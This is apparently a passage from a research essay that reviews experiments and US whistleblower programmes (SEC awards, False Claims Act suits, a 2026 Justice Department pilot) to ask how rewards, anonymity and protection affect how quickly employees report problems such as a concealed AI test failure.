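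Some people who act at the last moment may have planned to all along. *Let George Do It* describes an experiment, in groups of two to eight, designed to classify people by their motives for helping. Some people want to be the one who helps, while others wait until the last possible moment and help only if nobody else has. A group that includes someone of the second kind will produce a report, but only after most of the available time has passed.

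The other experiment in Kopányi-Peuker's summary, by Otsubo and Rapoport (2008), used groups of nine. Players volunteered earlier than the theory predicted, but the cost of volunteering affected their behavior in the predicted direction. This gives some support for using the waiting game to predict how costs affect delay, but less support for using it to predict the number of days. Neither experiment shows how delay changes as a group grows, because one used only groups of three and the other only groups of nine.

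A laboratory war of attrition in *Volunteering a Public Service* also tested the argument that one particular person should report at once. Group members differed, and each could wait for someone else to take on a costly role that would benefit them all. Only one equilibrium survived step-by-step reasoning about what each player would do at every later stage, the kind of reasoning that led Anna to report on the first day when the failure had a known end date. The players did not behave as if this equilibrium were the obvious way to play. If people don't follow the argument in a laboratory, where the rules and payoffs are spelled out, employees who must guess one another's costs are unlikely to follow it either. Explicitly appointing someone to report is therefore a safer way to avoid delay than trusting everyone to work out who should go first.

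### Insiders with and without something to gain

In the experiments described so far, the volunteer provides money or help. Choo, Grimm and colleagues (2019), in *Whistleblowing and diffusion of responsibility*, studied the disclosure of hidden information, which is closer to the reporting problem. They adapted the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a pot of money and the others can reject the offer. In their version, the proposer divides the pot among several people, but only some of them, the insiders, know its size. The outsiders see their offers but can't tell whether they are fair. An insider can pay to blow the whistle, which reveals the size of the pot.

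If the pot is small, an insider has a selfish reason to tell outsiders its size. A fair offer can look stingy to outsiders who think the pot is large, and she may lose money if they reject it. If the pot is large, she gains no money by telling them, so only concern for the outsiders can explain why she would.

When only one insider could blow the whistle, close to 60% did so, whether the pot was small or large. With two insiders, the share who blew the whistle dropped to 20% for large pots. It didn't drop significantly for small pots, even though each insider could have avoided the cost by leaving the job to the other. Choo and colleagues traced the drop for large pots to people who stopped blowing the whistle altogether, while those who continued behaved as before.

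If the two insiders decide independently, the chance that at least one of them reveals a large pot is 36%, compared with about 60% when there is only one insider. With a small pot, the chance rises to about 84%. The large-pot result is the clearest case in these experiments of an extra observer making the group as a whole less likely to report.

The formula for the one-shot game can explain both results. With two observers, each stays silent with probability *c*/*b*, the ratio of her cost to her benefit. An insider protecting a sum ten times her cost should stay silent only 10% of the time. An altruist for whom a report is barely worth the cost will report if she is alone, but will almost always leave it to a colleague if there is one. Alternatively, people may be willing to share responsibility for strangers' money but not to rely on someone else to protect their own. The experiment doesn't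 distinguish between these explanations.

Under either explanation, a second observer harms reporting most when people would report only to help others. An engineer who worries about the public but would not be harmed by the failure herself is in much the same position as an insider with a large pot.

### Why large groups rarely fail in the laboratory

A few people who report regardless of what others do can make a large group much more likely to report. Suppose that in the one-night game, where a report costs 40 units and is worth 200 to each observer, one person in ten always reports out of duty or guilt. In a group of five, the other observers compensate by reporting less often, and the chance that nobody reports stays at 13.4%. In a group of fifty, the others can safely stay silent all the time. Because they can't reduce their reporting any further, they can't fully offset the dutiful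 observers' reports, and the chance that nobody reports falls from 19.4% to 0.5%.

If one person in ten is dutiful, adding observers makes a report less likely up to 17 observers and more likely after that. This would explain why Kopányi-Peuker's large groups never failed although her groups of three often did. It would also explain why, when volunteering cost less, about a fifth of people volunteered in all but the smallest groups.

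Mistakes can have the same effect. Goeree and colleagues found that adding random errors to the equilibrium could explain why large groups rarely fail. If each of fifty people has a 5% chance of volunteering by mistake, at least one will do so 92% of the time. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* offers a related explanation, in which volunteering takes effort because people have to remember to do it or stay focused enough to avoid a slip. The chance of success can then rise or fall with group size, depending on how much each bit of extra effort helps.

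If large groups succeed in experiments because some players volunteer by mistake, we can learn little from their success about who would report an AI failure. A player in a laboratory can volunteer with a careless click that costs her a few euros, but an engineer is unlikely to file a complaint against her employer by accident. The experiments are more relevant if players volunteer out of a sense of duty, provided that some people's sense of duty is strong enough that they would report a failure even if they lost their job for it.

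### What small stakes leave untested

The participants in these experiments risked a few euros, 15 minutes or some embarrassment. None faced retaliation from an employer, and none would have to work with the rest of the group afterwards.

A large group's success may depend on people who report regardless of what others do, and higher stakes would probably make such people rarer. If only one person in a thousand would report regardless when it could end their career, instead of one in ten, a group of fifty has only about a 5% chance of including one. The other observers could then no longer always stay silent without risking a failure, and the chance that nobody reports in the one-night game returns to 19.4%. The theory could therefore be correct for a group of engineers even if it fails in a game played for a few euros.

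The experiments lasted only seconds or minutes, so they also give little idea of how long real observers would wait. A person who has hesitated for three minutes may well do nothing for the next three, but an employee has months to gather evidence, consult a lawyer or change her mind. She may also talk to her colleagues, which the students in the seizure experiment could not do.

Participants in the paid games also knew exactly how many people were in their group, and that a volunteer was needed. Students in the seizure experiment had to judge the situation for themselves. Afterwards, 20 of the 65 said they had wondered whether the seizure was fake, and 26 said they hadn't known exactly what was happening. An employee who sees a worrying test result may similarly be unsure whether it is serious, and may also not know who else has seen it.

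## Experiments on anonymity, protection and rewards

Experimenters have varied rewards and protection from retaliation one at a time and found that people don't treat them as interchangeable. In the models, by contrast, an award of 20 units shortens the wait for a report as much as a law that removes 20 units of expected retaliation. Most of the experiments put students in a mock company where a manager can cheat and an employee can report it. Researchers can then count the employees who keep quiet, which is rarely possible from records of real cases.

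Some people report misconduct even when they can only lose money by doing so. Bartuli, Mir Djawadi and Fahr (2016), in *Business Ethics in Organizations*, had 111 pairs of students work together for up to 16 rounds. From the sixth round on, the manager in each pair also received money to pass on to a real charity for children who had lost their parents to HIV, but could keep it instead. An employee who reported this always lost money, and the pair stopped working together. Of the 111 managers, 88 kept the money, and 33 of their 88 employees (38%) reported them. To be useful, a reward or protection has to raise reporting above a baseline like this.

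### Money and public approval

In *Motivating Whistleblowers*, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020) tested rewards on 471 participants in California. Each mock company had a manager and two employees. The manager could double the company's bonus fund by breaking the law, which took $1 from each of six participants who played the public. Each employee decided in advance whether to report the manager for breaking the law. Reporting cost the employee $2.50 and the manager $7, and the public got nothing back. In some sessions, the employee also received a $5 reward for reporting, for a net gain of $2.50.

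The researchers also varied between sessions whether the public knew that the manager's cheating cost them money, and whether the public could send a whistleblower a smiling or frowning face.

| What the public knew and could do | Reported without a reward | Reported with a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware of the harm, could not respond | 19% | 59% |
| Unaware of the harm, could send a face | 9% | 40% |
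| Aware of the harm, could not respond | 23% | 21% |
| Aware of the harm, could send a face | 18% | 57% |

The reward raised reporting by 31 to 40 percentage points in three of the four comparisons. Even so, at least 41% of employees in every group gave up a profit to stay silent. They had gained from the manager's cheating and had begun the session with team tasks meant to build loyalty.

The prospect of a smile or a frown lowered reporting by about 16 points when the public didn't know about the harm, presumably because employees expected to look like snitches. When the public did know, the same prospect raised reporting by about as much on average, but only because of the sessions with a reward. Anonymity therefore takes away credit as well as blame. It may help most with a concealed failure, since people who don't know they are in danger are unlikely to thank the person who reports it.

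Butler and colleagues expected a reward to make whistleblowers look greedy, and so make public approval a weaker incentive to report, but they found no sign of this. However, the reward had no detectable effect on reporting when the public knew about the harm and could not respond. One explanation they offer is that employees in this group already had a moral reason to report, and the payment displaced it. They didn't design the experiment to test this explanation, and each figure in the table is based on only 20 to 34 employees, so they could have missed a real increase of 20 points.

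Stronger evidence of displacement comes from outside the laboratory. Wallmeier, an economist at the University of Hamburg, cites a field experiment by Fiorin (2023) in which employees in an education system could report colleagues' absences. They were less willing to report when they were paid for it and the colleague would suffer consequences. Reporting a colleague for money may feel worse than reporting a boss.

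A reward doesn't have to go to the reporter. Kelly, Lennard and Tian compared cash with "prosocial" rewards, which leave the whistleblower personally worse off than cash would. Prosocial rewards made people more likely to report than no reward did, and motivated them no less than cash. The researchers found weak evidence that prosocial rewards worked by making the report seem more moral, and no evidence that cash did. If that holds up, a company worried that cash would displace its employees' moral motives could offer a prosocial reward instead.

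### Fines, instructions and the interests of the recipient

In the waiting game, a fine of 20 units for silence has the same effect as an award of 20. *Whistleblowing* (Schmolke and Utikal, 2016) compared the two in a laboratory. One player could increase his profit at the expense of others, and people who learned of it could inform an authority with the power to punish him. Rewards and fines both increased reporting, and fines had the strongest effect. This may be because, as Schmolke and Utikal had suggested, people who dislike losses more than they like equal gains will respond more to a fine.

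Laboratory experiments make fines for not reporting look more effective than they would be in practice, because the experimenter knows who saw the misconduct, while a regulator would have to prove who did. Rewards don't have this problem, because people who know something come forward to claim them.

Instructing people to report also increased reporting, even with no penalty for ignoring the instruction. A company could give such an instruction at almost no expense, and could address it to one named person.

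People harmed by the misconduct were more likely to report it than people who were unaffected or had profited from it. Schmolke and Utikal also varied how the misconduct affected the authority that received the report. Victims reported more often when the authority had also suffered from the misconduct than when it had gained or was unaffected. This is a problem for internal channels, because a company may profit, at least for a while, from the misconduct its employees are supposed to report to it.

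Employees also need some reason to think a report will get the wrongdoer punished. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) reports an experiment in which misconduct spread quickly when there was no reporting system or nobody used it. When punishment was severe and certain, people were willing to report, and misconduct dropped substantially.

Competition could make matters worse by giving a company more to gain from cheating. Ioannidis, in *The sound of silence*, tested this in a preregistered experiment with 240 participants, based on the game that Butler and colleagues designed. Three mock companies competed in a tournament. The one with the largest surplus gained another 50%, and the other two lost 25% each, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Whistleblowing and competition* (Ioannidis, 2025). Overall, competition had no significant effect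 on reporting. It reduced reporting among participants in Birmingham but not in Cambridge. Ioannidis treats that difference as exploratory, and it could easily be due to chance.

### Protection and the false reports it attracts

Employees in these experiments could usually report only real misconduct, but Wallmeier also allowed false reports. In his experiment, 147 students played managers, employees and third parties. A manager could embezzle 50 points, which made the third party lose 90. The employee could file a complaint whether or not the manager had embezzled, and every complaint led to an investigation.

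The manager could then either entrust the employee with points or take up to 30 points from him. Entrusted points tripled in value, and the employee could share them or keep them all. With immunity, the manager could not take points from an employee who had complained. With anonymity, she made her choice before learning whether he had complained.

| Protection | Reported real embezzlement | Complained about an honest manager | Managers who embezzled | Complaints that were true |
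|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 13% | 41% | 79% |
| Anonymity | 84% | 22% | 32% | 64% |
| Immunity | 87% | 31% | 24% | 47% |
| Both | 89% | 54% | 8% | 13% |

The last column is calculated from the averages in the other three. Immunity significantly increased both true and false complaints. Anonymity alone had no statistically significant effect on either, but only 38 employees played under anonymity. Immunity always came in the second half of a session, so practice could explain some of its apparent effect.

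Employees who filed false complaints had a clear motive. Without protection rules, most managers didn't trust their employee with any points, and most of those managers took the full 30 instead. An employee with immunity could prevent this by filing a complaint, true or not. In a real company, someone who expects to be fired for poor work could use a complaint in the same way.

With both protections, only about one complaint in eight was true, partly because employees made more false complaints. If managers had kept embezzling as often as before, the changes in how employees reported would still have lowered the share of true complaints from 79% to 53%. The rest of the drop occurred because the protections deterred embezzlement and left few cases to report truthfully.

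Investigators in Wallmeier's game had to act on every complaint, so false claims couldn't make them less willing to investigate. *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2020) studied prosecutors who could decide whether to investigate. When protection attracts false claims, each report is weaker evidence of misconduct, so prosecutors have less reason to act on it. More reports then don't necessarily lead to more investigations, and misconduct becomes harder to deter.

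Wallmeier's figures can illustrate this. Suppose a prosecutor finds an investigation worthwhile only if at least 30% of complaints are true. Without protection, complaints reach that threshold if at least 7% of managers embezzle. If employees complain as often as they did with both protections, complaints reach it only if at least 21% of managers embezzle. At the 8% in the table, the prosecutor would stop investigating, and managers would soon notice that they could embezzle safely. Embezzlement would then rise until complaints were worth investigating again. So the combination that deterred managers best when investigations were automatic could deter them less than no protection when investigators can choose whether to investigate.

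Protection also harmed the working relationship. With anonymity alone, 34% of managers entrusted their employee with anything, compared with 17% with both protections. Wallmeier found that managers were more trusting after they had embezzled without being reported, perhaps because they took the silence for loyalty. With both protections, employees reported every case of embezzlement, so this never happened. We may not regret losing trust that rests on concealed theft, but managers and employees both benefited from the cooperation it supported.

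### Hiding real complaints among random ones

Anonymity protects people who report only if enough others could have made the same report. A survey can also protect them by recording some complaints that nobody made. Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, tried this at a large garment manufacturer in Bangladesh. They phoned workers and asked whether their direct supervisor had threatened them or harassed them physically or sexually. According to the researchers' summary on VoxDev, an economics website, 2,245 workers took part.

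*Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Heath, 2024) describes an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned workers to one of two survey methods. Some answered direct questions. For the others, the survey changed a fixed share of "no" answers to "yes" at random, so a supervisor who saw a complaint on record could not tell whether the worker had made it.

The company can still work out how many workers complained. Suppose the survey turns one in five "no" answers into a complaint, and 59 workers out of 1,000 really complain. About 188 of the other 941 go on record as complaining too, which makes 247 in all. If *p* is the share of workers who really complained and *g* is the share of "no" answers that the survey changes, then:

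Recorded share = p + g(1 − p), and therefore p = (recorded share − g)/(1 − g)

Here *p* is (0.247 − 0.2)/0.8, or 5.9%. The estimate is less precise than a direct count, because chance affects how many answers the survey changes. With 1,000 workers, the margin of error is about 3.3 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for a direct question.

When asked directly, 1.5% of the Bangladeshi workers reported physical harassment, 1.8% sexual harassment and 9.9% threats. Random recording raised these rates by 290%, 271% and 45%, to about 5.9%, 6.7% and 14.4%. In each case, four or five more workers in every hundred reported a problem, even though the relative increases differ widely.

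Two other measures had less effect. Interviewers tried to build rapport with some workers, which had no significant effect overall. Boudreau and colleagues also removed the information that linked answers to a worker's team. This should have made workers harder to identify, but it didn't significantly increase reporting, and it prevented the company from seeing which teams had a problem. Workers may have trusted being able to deny a complaint more than a promise to delete information.

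Nobody checked whether the extra complaints were true, and a worker who can deny having made a complaint can also safely make a false one. But the workers had little to gain from lying, since a complaint gave them no immunity or money. They also didn't have to come forward, because someone telephoned and asked them, so the results may partly show that a company can learn a good deal by asking.

The method is much better at measuring a common problem than at detecting a single hidden failure. Suppose that five people know about a dangerous test result and that the survey again changes one "no" in five. Even if none of them complains, there is a 67% chance that at least one complaint is recorded. To keep false alarms below 1%, the recipient would have to wait for recorded complaints from four of the five. If only one person really complained, the record would reach four complaints only 3% of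 the time. Random recording protects the reporter, but in a small group the recipient again needs corroboration.

### What people say they would do

Many researchers ask people whether they would report misconduct. Fischer and Gollwitzer (2023), in *Whistleblowing Paradigms*, review this method alongside three others (asking people to recall real cases, staging misconduct in front of them, and having them play economic games) and find that each has weaknesses. People may overstate their willingness to report when asked, and Bartuli and colleagues cite reviews that found large differences between intended and actual reporting.

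Oelrich (2021), in *Intention without action*, surveyed 1,416 employees in China, Germany and Russia and compared answers about hypothetical reporting decisions with answers about real ones. The same factors influenced both kinds of decision. But employees who considered a hypothetical case underestimated how much the fear of retaliation would hold them back and how much a company's compliance measures, such as a code of conduct, training and a compliance officer, would help. Seniority made no clear difference.

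If employees of an AI company were asked whether they would report a dangerous failure, their answers would therefore probably be too optimistic and understate the importance of protection. Oelrich's data on real decisions are also self-reported, so they may be somewhat flattering. Laboratory games avoid this problem because the decisions have real consequences, but an employee in Wallmeier's game risked losing at most 30 points.

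### Several observers, and the time they take

The three measures are hard to rank by how many true reports they produce, because the experiments started from very different reporting rates. Rewards at least roughly tripled reporting in most of Butler and colleagues' comparisons, where only 9–19% reported without them. Immunity added only 15 points in Wallmeier's experiment, where 72% already reported without it. Immunity clearly increased false reports, and adding anonymity to immunity increased them further. Whether rewards also increase false reports has not been fairly tested, because employees in Butler and colleagues' experiment could report only a manager who had really broken the law. The evidence that anonymity increases true reports is weaker than the evidence for immunity or rewards, unless we count random recording as a form of anonymity.

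These experiments also mostly leave out free-riding. Butler and colleagues deliberately excluded it by having the computer pick one of the two employees at random and ignore the other's decision, so each had to decide as if nobody else could report. Ioannidis used the same rule. In Wallmeier's game each manager had only one employee, and each worker in Bangladesh was asked about her own treatment.

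A measure may affect a group of observers differently from a lone observer. In the one-night game where a report is worth 200 units, protection that lowers the cost from 40 units to 22 makes no difference to a lone observer, because she reports either way. With five observers, the same protection cuts the chance that nobody reports from 13.4% to 6.3%. An experiment with one observer would miss this benefit. Choo and colleagues found that a second insider sharply reduced reporting when the insiders had nothing to gain. A natural next step would be to repeat their experiment with a reward or protection.

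Experiments on cartels, groups of companies that secretly agree to keep prices high, include several potential reporters. In one by Bigoni and co-authors (2012), described by Schmolke and Utikal and by Butler and colleagues, rewarding a member that reported the cartel led to very high reporting rates. The two summaries differ on how well the reward prevented cartels from forming. Ioannidis cites another experiment, by Hamaguchi and co-authors (2009), in which leniency for members that reported was more effective in cartels of seven than in cartels of two. This fits the prediction that observers race to report when they gain from reporting, since a larger cartel has more members who might report first. But cartel members are offenders trying to escape a fine, an incentive that an engineer who has done nothing wrong lacks.

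Almost none of these experiments measure how soon people report. In the experiment by Butler and colleagues, employees made a single decision, before they knew whether there was anything to report. In the one by Bartuli and colleagues, employees worked through many rounds, but each was the only person who could report, so none could wait for a colleague to do it. We therefore have only the models' predictions of how awards, protection and anonymity affect the number of days before a group's first report.

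## The record of whistleblower programmes outside AI

People who report fraud to the US government can lose their careers, and a few become millionaires, so their decisions involve far higher stakes than those in any experiment. Two large American programmes, one at the SEC and the other under the False Claims Act, have run long enough to leave useful records. Congress designed neither for AI failures. Broadly, they would cover an AI company's concealed test result only if the company had also misled investors or defrauded the government.

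### How the SEC programme works

The SEC pays a whistleblower 10–30% of the money it collects if she volunteers original information that leads to a successful case. Information is original if it comes from her own knowledge or analysis and the SEC doesn't already have it from someone else. It isn't voluntary if the SEC has already asked her about the subject. Both rules make waiting risky, because she can lose the award if a colleague reports the information or the SEC questions her first. If she reports inside her company and then goes to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats her information as submitted on the date of her internal report.

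A whistleblower can file anonymously with the SEC if a lawyer represents her, but she must tell the agency who she is before it pays her. After that, the programme offers her only confidentiality.

Several people can receive awards in the same case, but the 30% ceiling applies to all of them together. If the SEC collects $10 million, a single whistleblower can receive up to $3 million, and two who contribute equally can receive up to $1.5 million each. When dividing an award, the SEC often looks at how significant each person's information was and when it arrived, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

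Some whistleblowers file jointly, which removes the race between them. One group that together exposed their employer's misrepresentations received more than $4.5 million in 2025, and another group shared about $12 million. In the waiting game, this corresponds to observers talking to one another and agreeing to act, although each may still suffer retaliation.

The SEC reduces awards for unreasonable delay, which partly offsets the incentive to wait while an award grows. If the largest possible award is unlikely to exceed $5 million, the SEC presumes that a whistleblower should receive the maximum share, 30% of the sanction, unless she delayed unreasonably, shared the blame or interfered with internal reporting. If a delay cut her share from 30% to 10%, the sanction would have to triple for her to break even. Even with large sums on offer, the SEC reduced eight awards for unreasonable delay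 in fiscal year 2025. It does not state how long those whistleblowers waited or whether any of them had hoped that a colleague would report first.

### Tips, awards and the wait for payment

The SEC's fiscal year ends in September. The award figures for 2024 come from the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024).

| Fiscal year | Tips | Tips from the same two people | People who won awards | Total awards |
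|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 25,000 | Over 14,000 | 47 | Over $255 million |
| 2025 | About 27,000 | About 12,000 | 48 | Over $60 million |

Excluding tips from the two prolific tipsters, the number of tips rose by more than a third, from under 11,000 to about 15,000. The average award fell from about $5.4 million to about $1.3 million over the same period. This doesn't mean that smaller awards attract more tips, because people who filed in 2025 may have had earlier, larger awards in mind, and the amount of fraud may also have changed.

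Awards have stayed low since then. The SEC denied all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal year 2026, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* (Wang, 2026) reported that by August, total payouts were slightly above the previous year's, but the average award was the smallest in the programme's history.

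In 2025 the SEC granted awards to 48 people and denied them to 275, so about one in seven claimants succeeded. This is a better guide to the chance of success than dividing the 48 awards by the year's 27,000 tips, which gives one in 560. Awards in one year are for tips from earlier years, and most tips never lead to a claim for an award.

The SEC's accounts show that even a successful claimant may have to wait for the money, so an employee who loses her job can't rely on an award to pay her rent. The SEC paid whistleblowers about $170 million in 2025, while the amount it still owed them fell by about $105 million. Most of the money therefore went to people who had won their awards in earlier years. In one case the SEC granted an award but paid nothing, because it had not yet collected anything from the wrongdoer. The SEC's annual report doesn't give an average time from tip to award.

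The number of tips also affects how soon the SEC can act on each one. Beri and Baker cite a 2023 estimate that 30–50 employees sift through the tips. At the 2025 volume, each employee would have 540–900 tips a year.

### Suing on the government's behalf

Under the False Claims Act, a whistleblower files a lawsuit, which the court keeps secret while the government investigates and decides whether to take over the case. If the government declines, she can continue alone, and her share of the proceeds is then normally 25–30% instead of 15–25%. Under the SEC programme, a whistleblower submits a tip and earns nothing unless the authorities bring a successful case.

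The right to continue a case without the government can be valuable. Cases that the government had declined to join brought in more than $2 billion in fiscal year 2025, nearly double the previous record, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn. The right also makes reporting less risky for a whistleblower who fears that officials will ignore her, if her lawyers are willing to pursue the case alone.

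The Act is harsher on whistleblowers in other ways. Their names usually become public once the court unseals the case. Under the first-to-file rule, a colleague who files second generally gets nothing, whereas the SEC can divide an award between them.

Whistleblowers filed a record 1,297 suits in fiscal year 2025, up from 980 the year before, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. More than $5.3 billion of that year's settlements and judgments came from whistleblowers' suits, many of them filed in earlier years. Whistleblowers received only about $330 million, down from $479 million in 2024, according to Winston & Strawn. That is about 6% of the $5.3 billion, well below the usual minimum of 15%. The firm suggests that appeals may have delayed some payments, so the $5.3 billion probably includes judgments that defendants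 are still fighting.

The Justice Department's annual announcement doesn't give an average duration for these cases either. In May, however, the Justice Department (2026) announced a faster procedure for suits about fraud on government benefits. Officials will promptly pass new cases to criminal prosecutors and to the agency that runs the programme, and will ask that agency for data that might corroborate the whistleblower's account. The agency may also suspend payments to the suspected fraudster, which could stop the harm long before the lawsuit ends.

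### A smaller award, paid sooner

On 1 October 2026 Colin McDonald, the head of the Justice Department's National Fraud Enforcement Division, issued Directive 26-12, on corporate fraud. It instructed the division's leaders to design programmes that encourage whistleblowing, but it did not create an award. On 20 October the Justice Department (2026) announced the Fraud Whistleblower Incentive Program, which pays $10,000–30,000 for information that leads to criminal charges. Most government programmes pay only after the case and any appeals are over. The department expects people to report sooner if they are more certain how much they will be paid and when.

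The Justice Department's corporate enforcement directive calls for policies that encourage and protect whistleblowers who took part in the crime, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Fraud Division Issues Corporate Enforcement Directive*. But the department's *Whistleblower Rewards Program* (2026) limits the new awards to people who did not actively participate. This could exclude some of the best-informed observers. In Beri and Baker's sample, 20–33% of the whistleblowers were complicit in the wrongdoing.

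The programme is a three-year pilot with $25 million from the Treasury, according to Crowell & Moring's *New Developments In DOJ Whistleblower Policies And HHS Disclosures* (2026). If all of the money went to awards, it would fund 833 awards at the top rate. Prosecutors can refuse to pay even when a tip leads to charges, and they pay nothing while the charges remain secret. They may pay several people in the same case if each qualifies independently. This rule makes observers less afraid of filing second, but it also gives them less reason to report quickly.

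The award doesn't grow with the fraud, so it gives nobody a reason to let the fraud continue. But a whistleblower can later claim a larger award under another programme, and that award may depend on the size of the fraud. The new programme covers only fraud in health care and in certain government programmes. Its payments would also be small for an employee with shares worth millions.

### What happens when money or risk changes

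A rise in tips doesn't prove that a programme works, because some people would have reported anyway. To measure the effect of an award or of protection, researchers need to compare people who are alike except in what they stand to gain or lose by reporting.

In their 2010 paper *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales traced who had exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC. In health care, where the government pays many of the bills and whistleblowers can often sue under the False Claims Act, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries.

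The difference is consistent with money encouraging employees to report, but health care may also differ in other ways, such as how easily a billing clerk can recognise a false claim. The percentages cover only frauds that came to light. If awards led employees to expose frauds that a journalist would have exposed a month later, the employees' share would rise even though no additional frauds were discovered.

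In *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021), Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos compared lawsuits under the False Claims Act. Some federal appeals courts interpret the Act more favourably to whistleblowers than others, so similar cases may promise more money in some parts of the country. Where the financial incentives were stronger, whistleblowers filed more suits. The government investigated those suits for longer and joined a larger share of them, and more of them ended in settlements. This suggests that the money didn't simply attract weak claims.

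This is better evidence about cause than a comparison between industries, because the same law applies everywhere and no single company controls how an appeals court interprets it. Courts may still differ for reasons connected with local fraud, or lawyers may choose where to file. The study also can't show that people reported sooner after they discovered a fraud. The longer investigations show why more reports may not end the wrongdoing sooner.

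In another 2021 paper, *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing*, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos found that American employees made more complaints about workplace safety when their state's unemployment benefits were higher. Higher benefits reduce the financial damage of losing a job, so an employee who fears dismissal risks less by complaining.

In the model's terms, higher benefits lower *c* without changing the hazard, so this is a fairly direct test of whether the cost of reporting matters. The main doubt is whether benefits rose while workplaces were changing for other reasons, such as a recession that led employers to cut spending on safety. The result may also have little bearing on AI engineers, whose salaries and shares are worth far more than any unemployment benefit. They could fear retaliation just as much, but slightly higher benefits would do little to reduce that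 fear.

### After the report

How quickly the recipient of a report acts also matters. In *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (2018), Andrew Call and three co-authors compared enforcement cases over false financial statements with and without employee whistleblowers. In cases with a whistleblower, regulators began proceedings sooner, companies and their staff paid larger penalties, and guilty executives received longer prison sentences.

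Whistleblowers may speed up cases, since an insider can tell investigators which documents to ask for. But they may be more likely to come forward when the evidence is strong or the fraud is serious, and regulators might have handled those cases faster and imposed harsher penalties anyway. Call and his colleagues could adjust for differences they could measure, but not for everything an insider knew when she decided to report. Their sample also includes only cases in which the authorities took action, so it leaves out whistleblowers whom the authorities ignored.

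In their 2020 paper *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied more than a million reports that employees had made through the internal systems of over 1,000 American companies. Companies with more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and paid less to settle them. An increase of one standard deviation in the use of the system was associated with about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and 20% lower settlements over three years.

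Many internal reports therefore don't necessarily mean that a company is badly run. The reports may have helped managers fix problems before anyone sued. Well-run companies may also both encourage employees to speak up and give them less to complain about. The study can't fully separate these explanations, because nobody assigned reporting systems to companies at random. If a company with hostile managers bought the same hotline, its employees might not use it.

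### Thirty famous whistleblowers

The studies of lawsuits and complaints contain little about what the people involved were thinking. Beri and Baker looked at far fewer cases in much more detail. They drew 30 cases at random from lists kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American organisation that supports whistleblowers. They spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, using interviews and press reports to fill in 58 fields. They left a field blank when the evidence was poor, so many of their results are ranges.

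The cases come from 15 industries, and 73% took place in the United States. The average whistleblower was 45 years old, and about 80% of the insiders were executives or mid-level employees. The median organisation had about 38,000 employees. In at least 67% of the cases, an earlier whistleblower had reported the same organisation.

Beri and Baker found that 57–67% of the 30 people in their sample faced retaliation. Harassment was the most common form, in 27–37% of the cases, and at least four people received death threats. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found a higher rate among the employees in their sample whose names became known: in 82% of those cases, the employees said that they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly.

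At least 67% of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied first reported the problem within a year of discovering it, and the average delay in the 25 cases with enough information was under a year. Even a delay of a few months is long if a dangerous AI model is already in use.

Only four of the 30, or 13%, tried to stay anonymous. All four succeeded at first, but two later lost their anonymity. The way the sample was drawn probably explains much of this low figure, since a whistleblower nobody can name is unlikely to become famous. Beri and Baker also suggest that people under severe stress may not think carefully about how to protect themselves. Some whistleblowers may want publicity because an employer that punishes a well-known critic is easier to catch.

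At least 87% of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied appeared to have a moral motive, but for most of them it may not have been the only one. At least a third also seemed to hold a grudge, and 27% had some financial motive, even though only four people used a legal procedure that could have paid them an award. Whistleblowers have good reason to describe their own motives as noble, so Beri and Baker compared several accounts of each case and considered what colleagues who kept quiet stood to gain or lose. This reduces the problem, but an outsider still can't be sure why someone acted.

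### The people missing from the records

In at least 13 of the 30 cases (43%), fear of retaliation weighed against reporting, but the whistleblowers reported anyway. Because the sample includes only successful whistleblowers, it can't show whether that fear keeps other people silent. To find out, we would also need to know how common the fear is among people who never report.

Suppose that 1,000 people knew about the wrongdoing in these cases and 30 reported it, 13 of whom feared retaliation. If 90% of the silent people were also afraid, then 1.5% of the fearful people reported, compared with 15% of the others, and fear would appear to be a powerful deterrent. If only 43% of the silent people were afraid, then 3% of each group reported, and fear would appear to make no difference. The data on the 30 people who reported would be the same in both scenarios, so that data alone can't show whether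 fear deterred reporting.

The delay figures also leave out colleagues who stayed silent, so the typical observer may wait much longer than the typical whistleblower. The bias in the retaliation figures could go either way. People who expected the worst treatment may have stayed silent, which would make reporting look safer than it is. But a dramatic dismissal can make a case famous, which would make reporting look more dangerous than it is. Famous cases also seem unusual in other ways. At least 90% of Beri and Baker's whistleblowers were insiders, compared with 62% in SEC figures that Beri and Baker cite.

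*How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, a later paper by Dyck, Morse and Zingales, estimates that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times. After the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its clients had to hire new auditors and came under much closer scrutiny. This scrutiny fell on all of Andersen's clients, whether or not anyone inside had reported a fraud, so it could be used to estimate how much fraud normally stays hidden. The result doesn't show how many employees knew about the hidden frauds, or why they kept quiet.

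### Does the number of observers matter in practice?

None of these studies shows how the number of people who know about a problem affects the chance that someone reports it or how long that takes. They measure how reporting changes with money, the cost of losing a job or a company's internal systems, or they describe what happens after someone has reported. None counts the people who knew about each problem and could have reported it.

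The size of an organisation is a poor substitute for the number of people who knew about a problem. Only three people may know about a fraud in a company of 38,000, while everyone in a company of 50 may know about another. The number of reports doesn't help much either, because ten reports could come from ten of the twelve people who saw a failure or from ten of a thousand.

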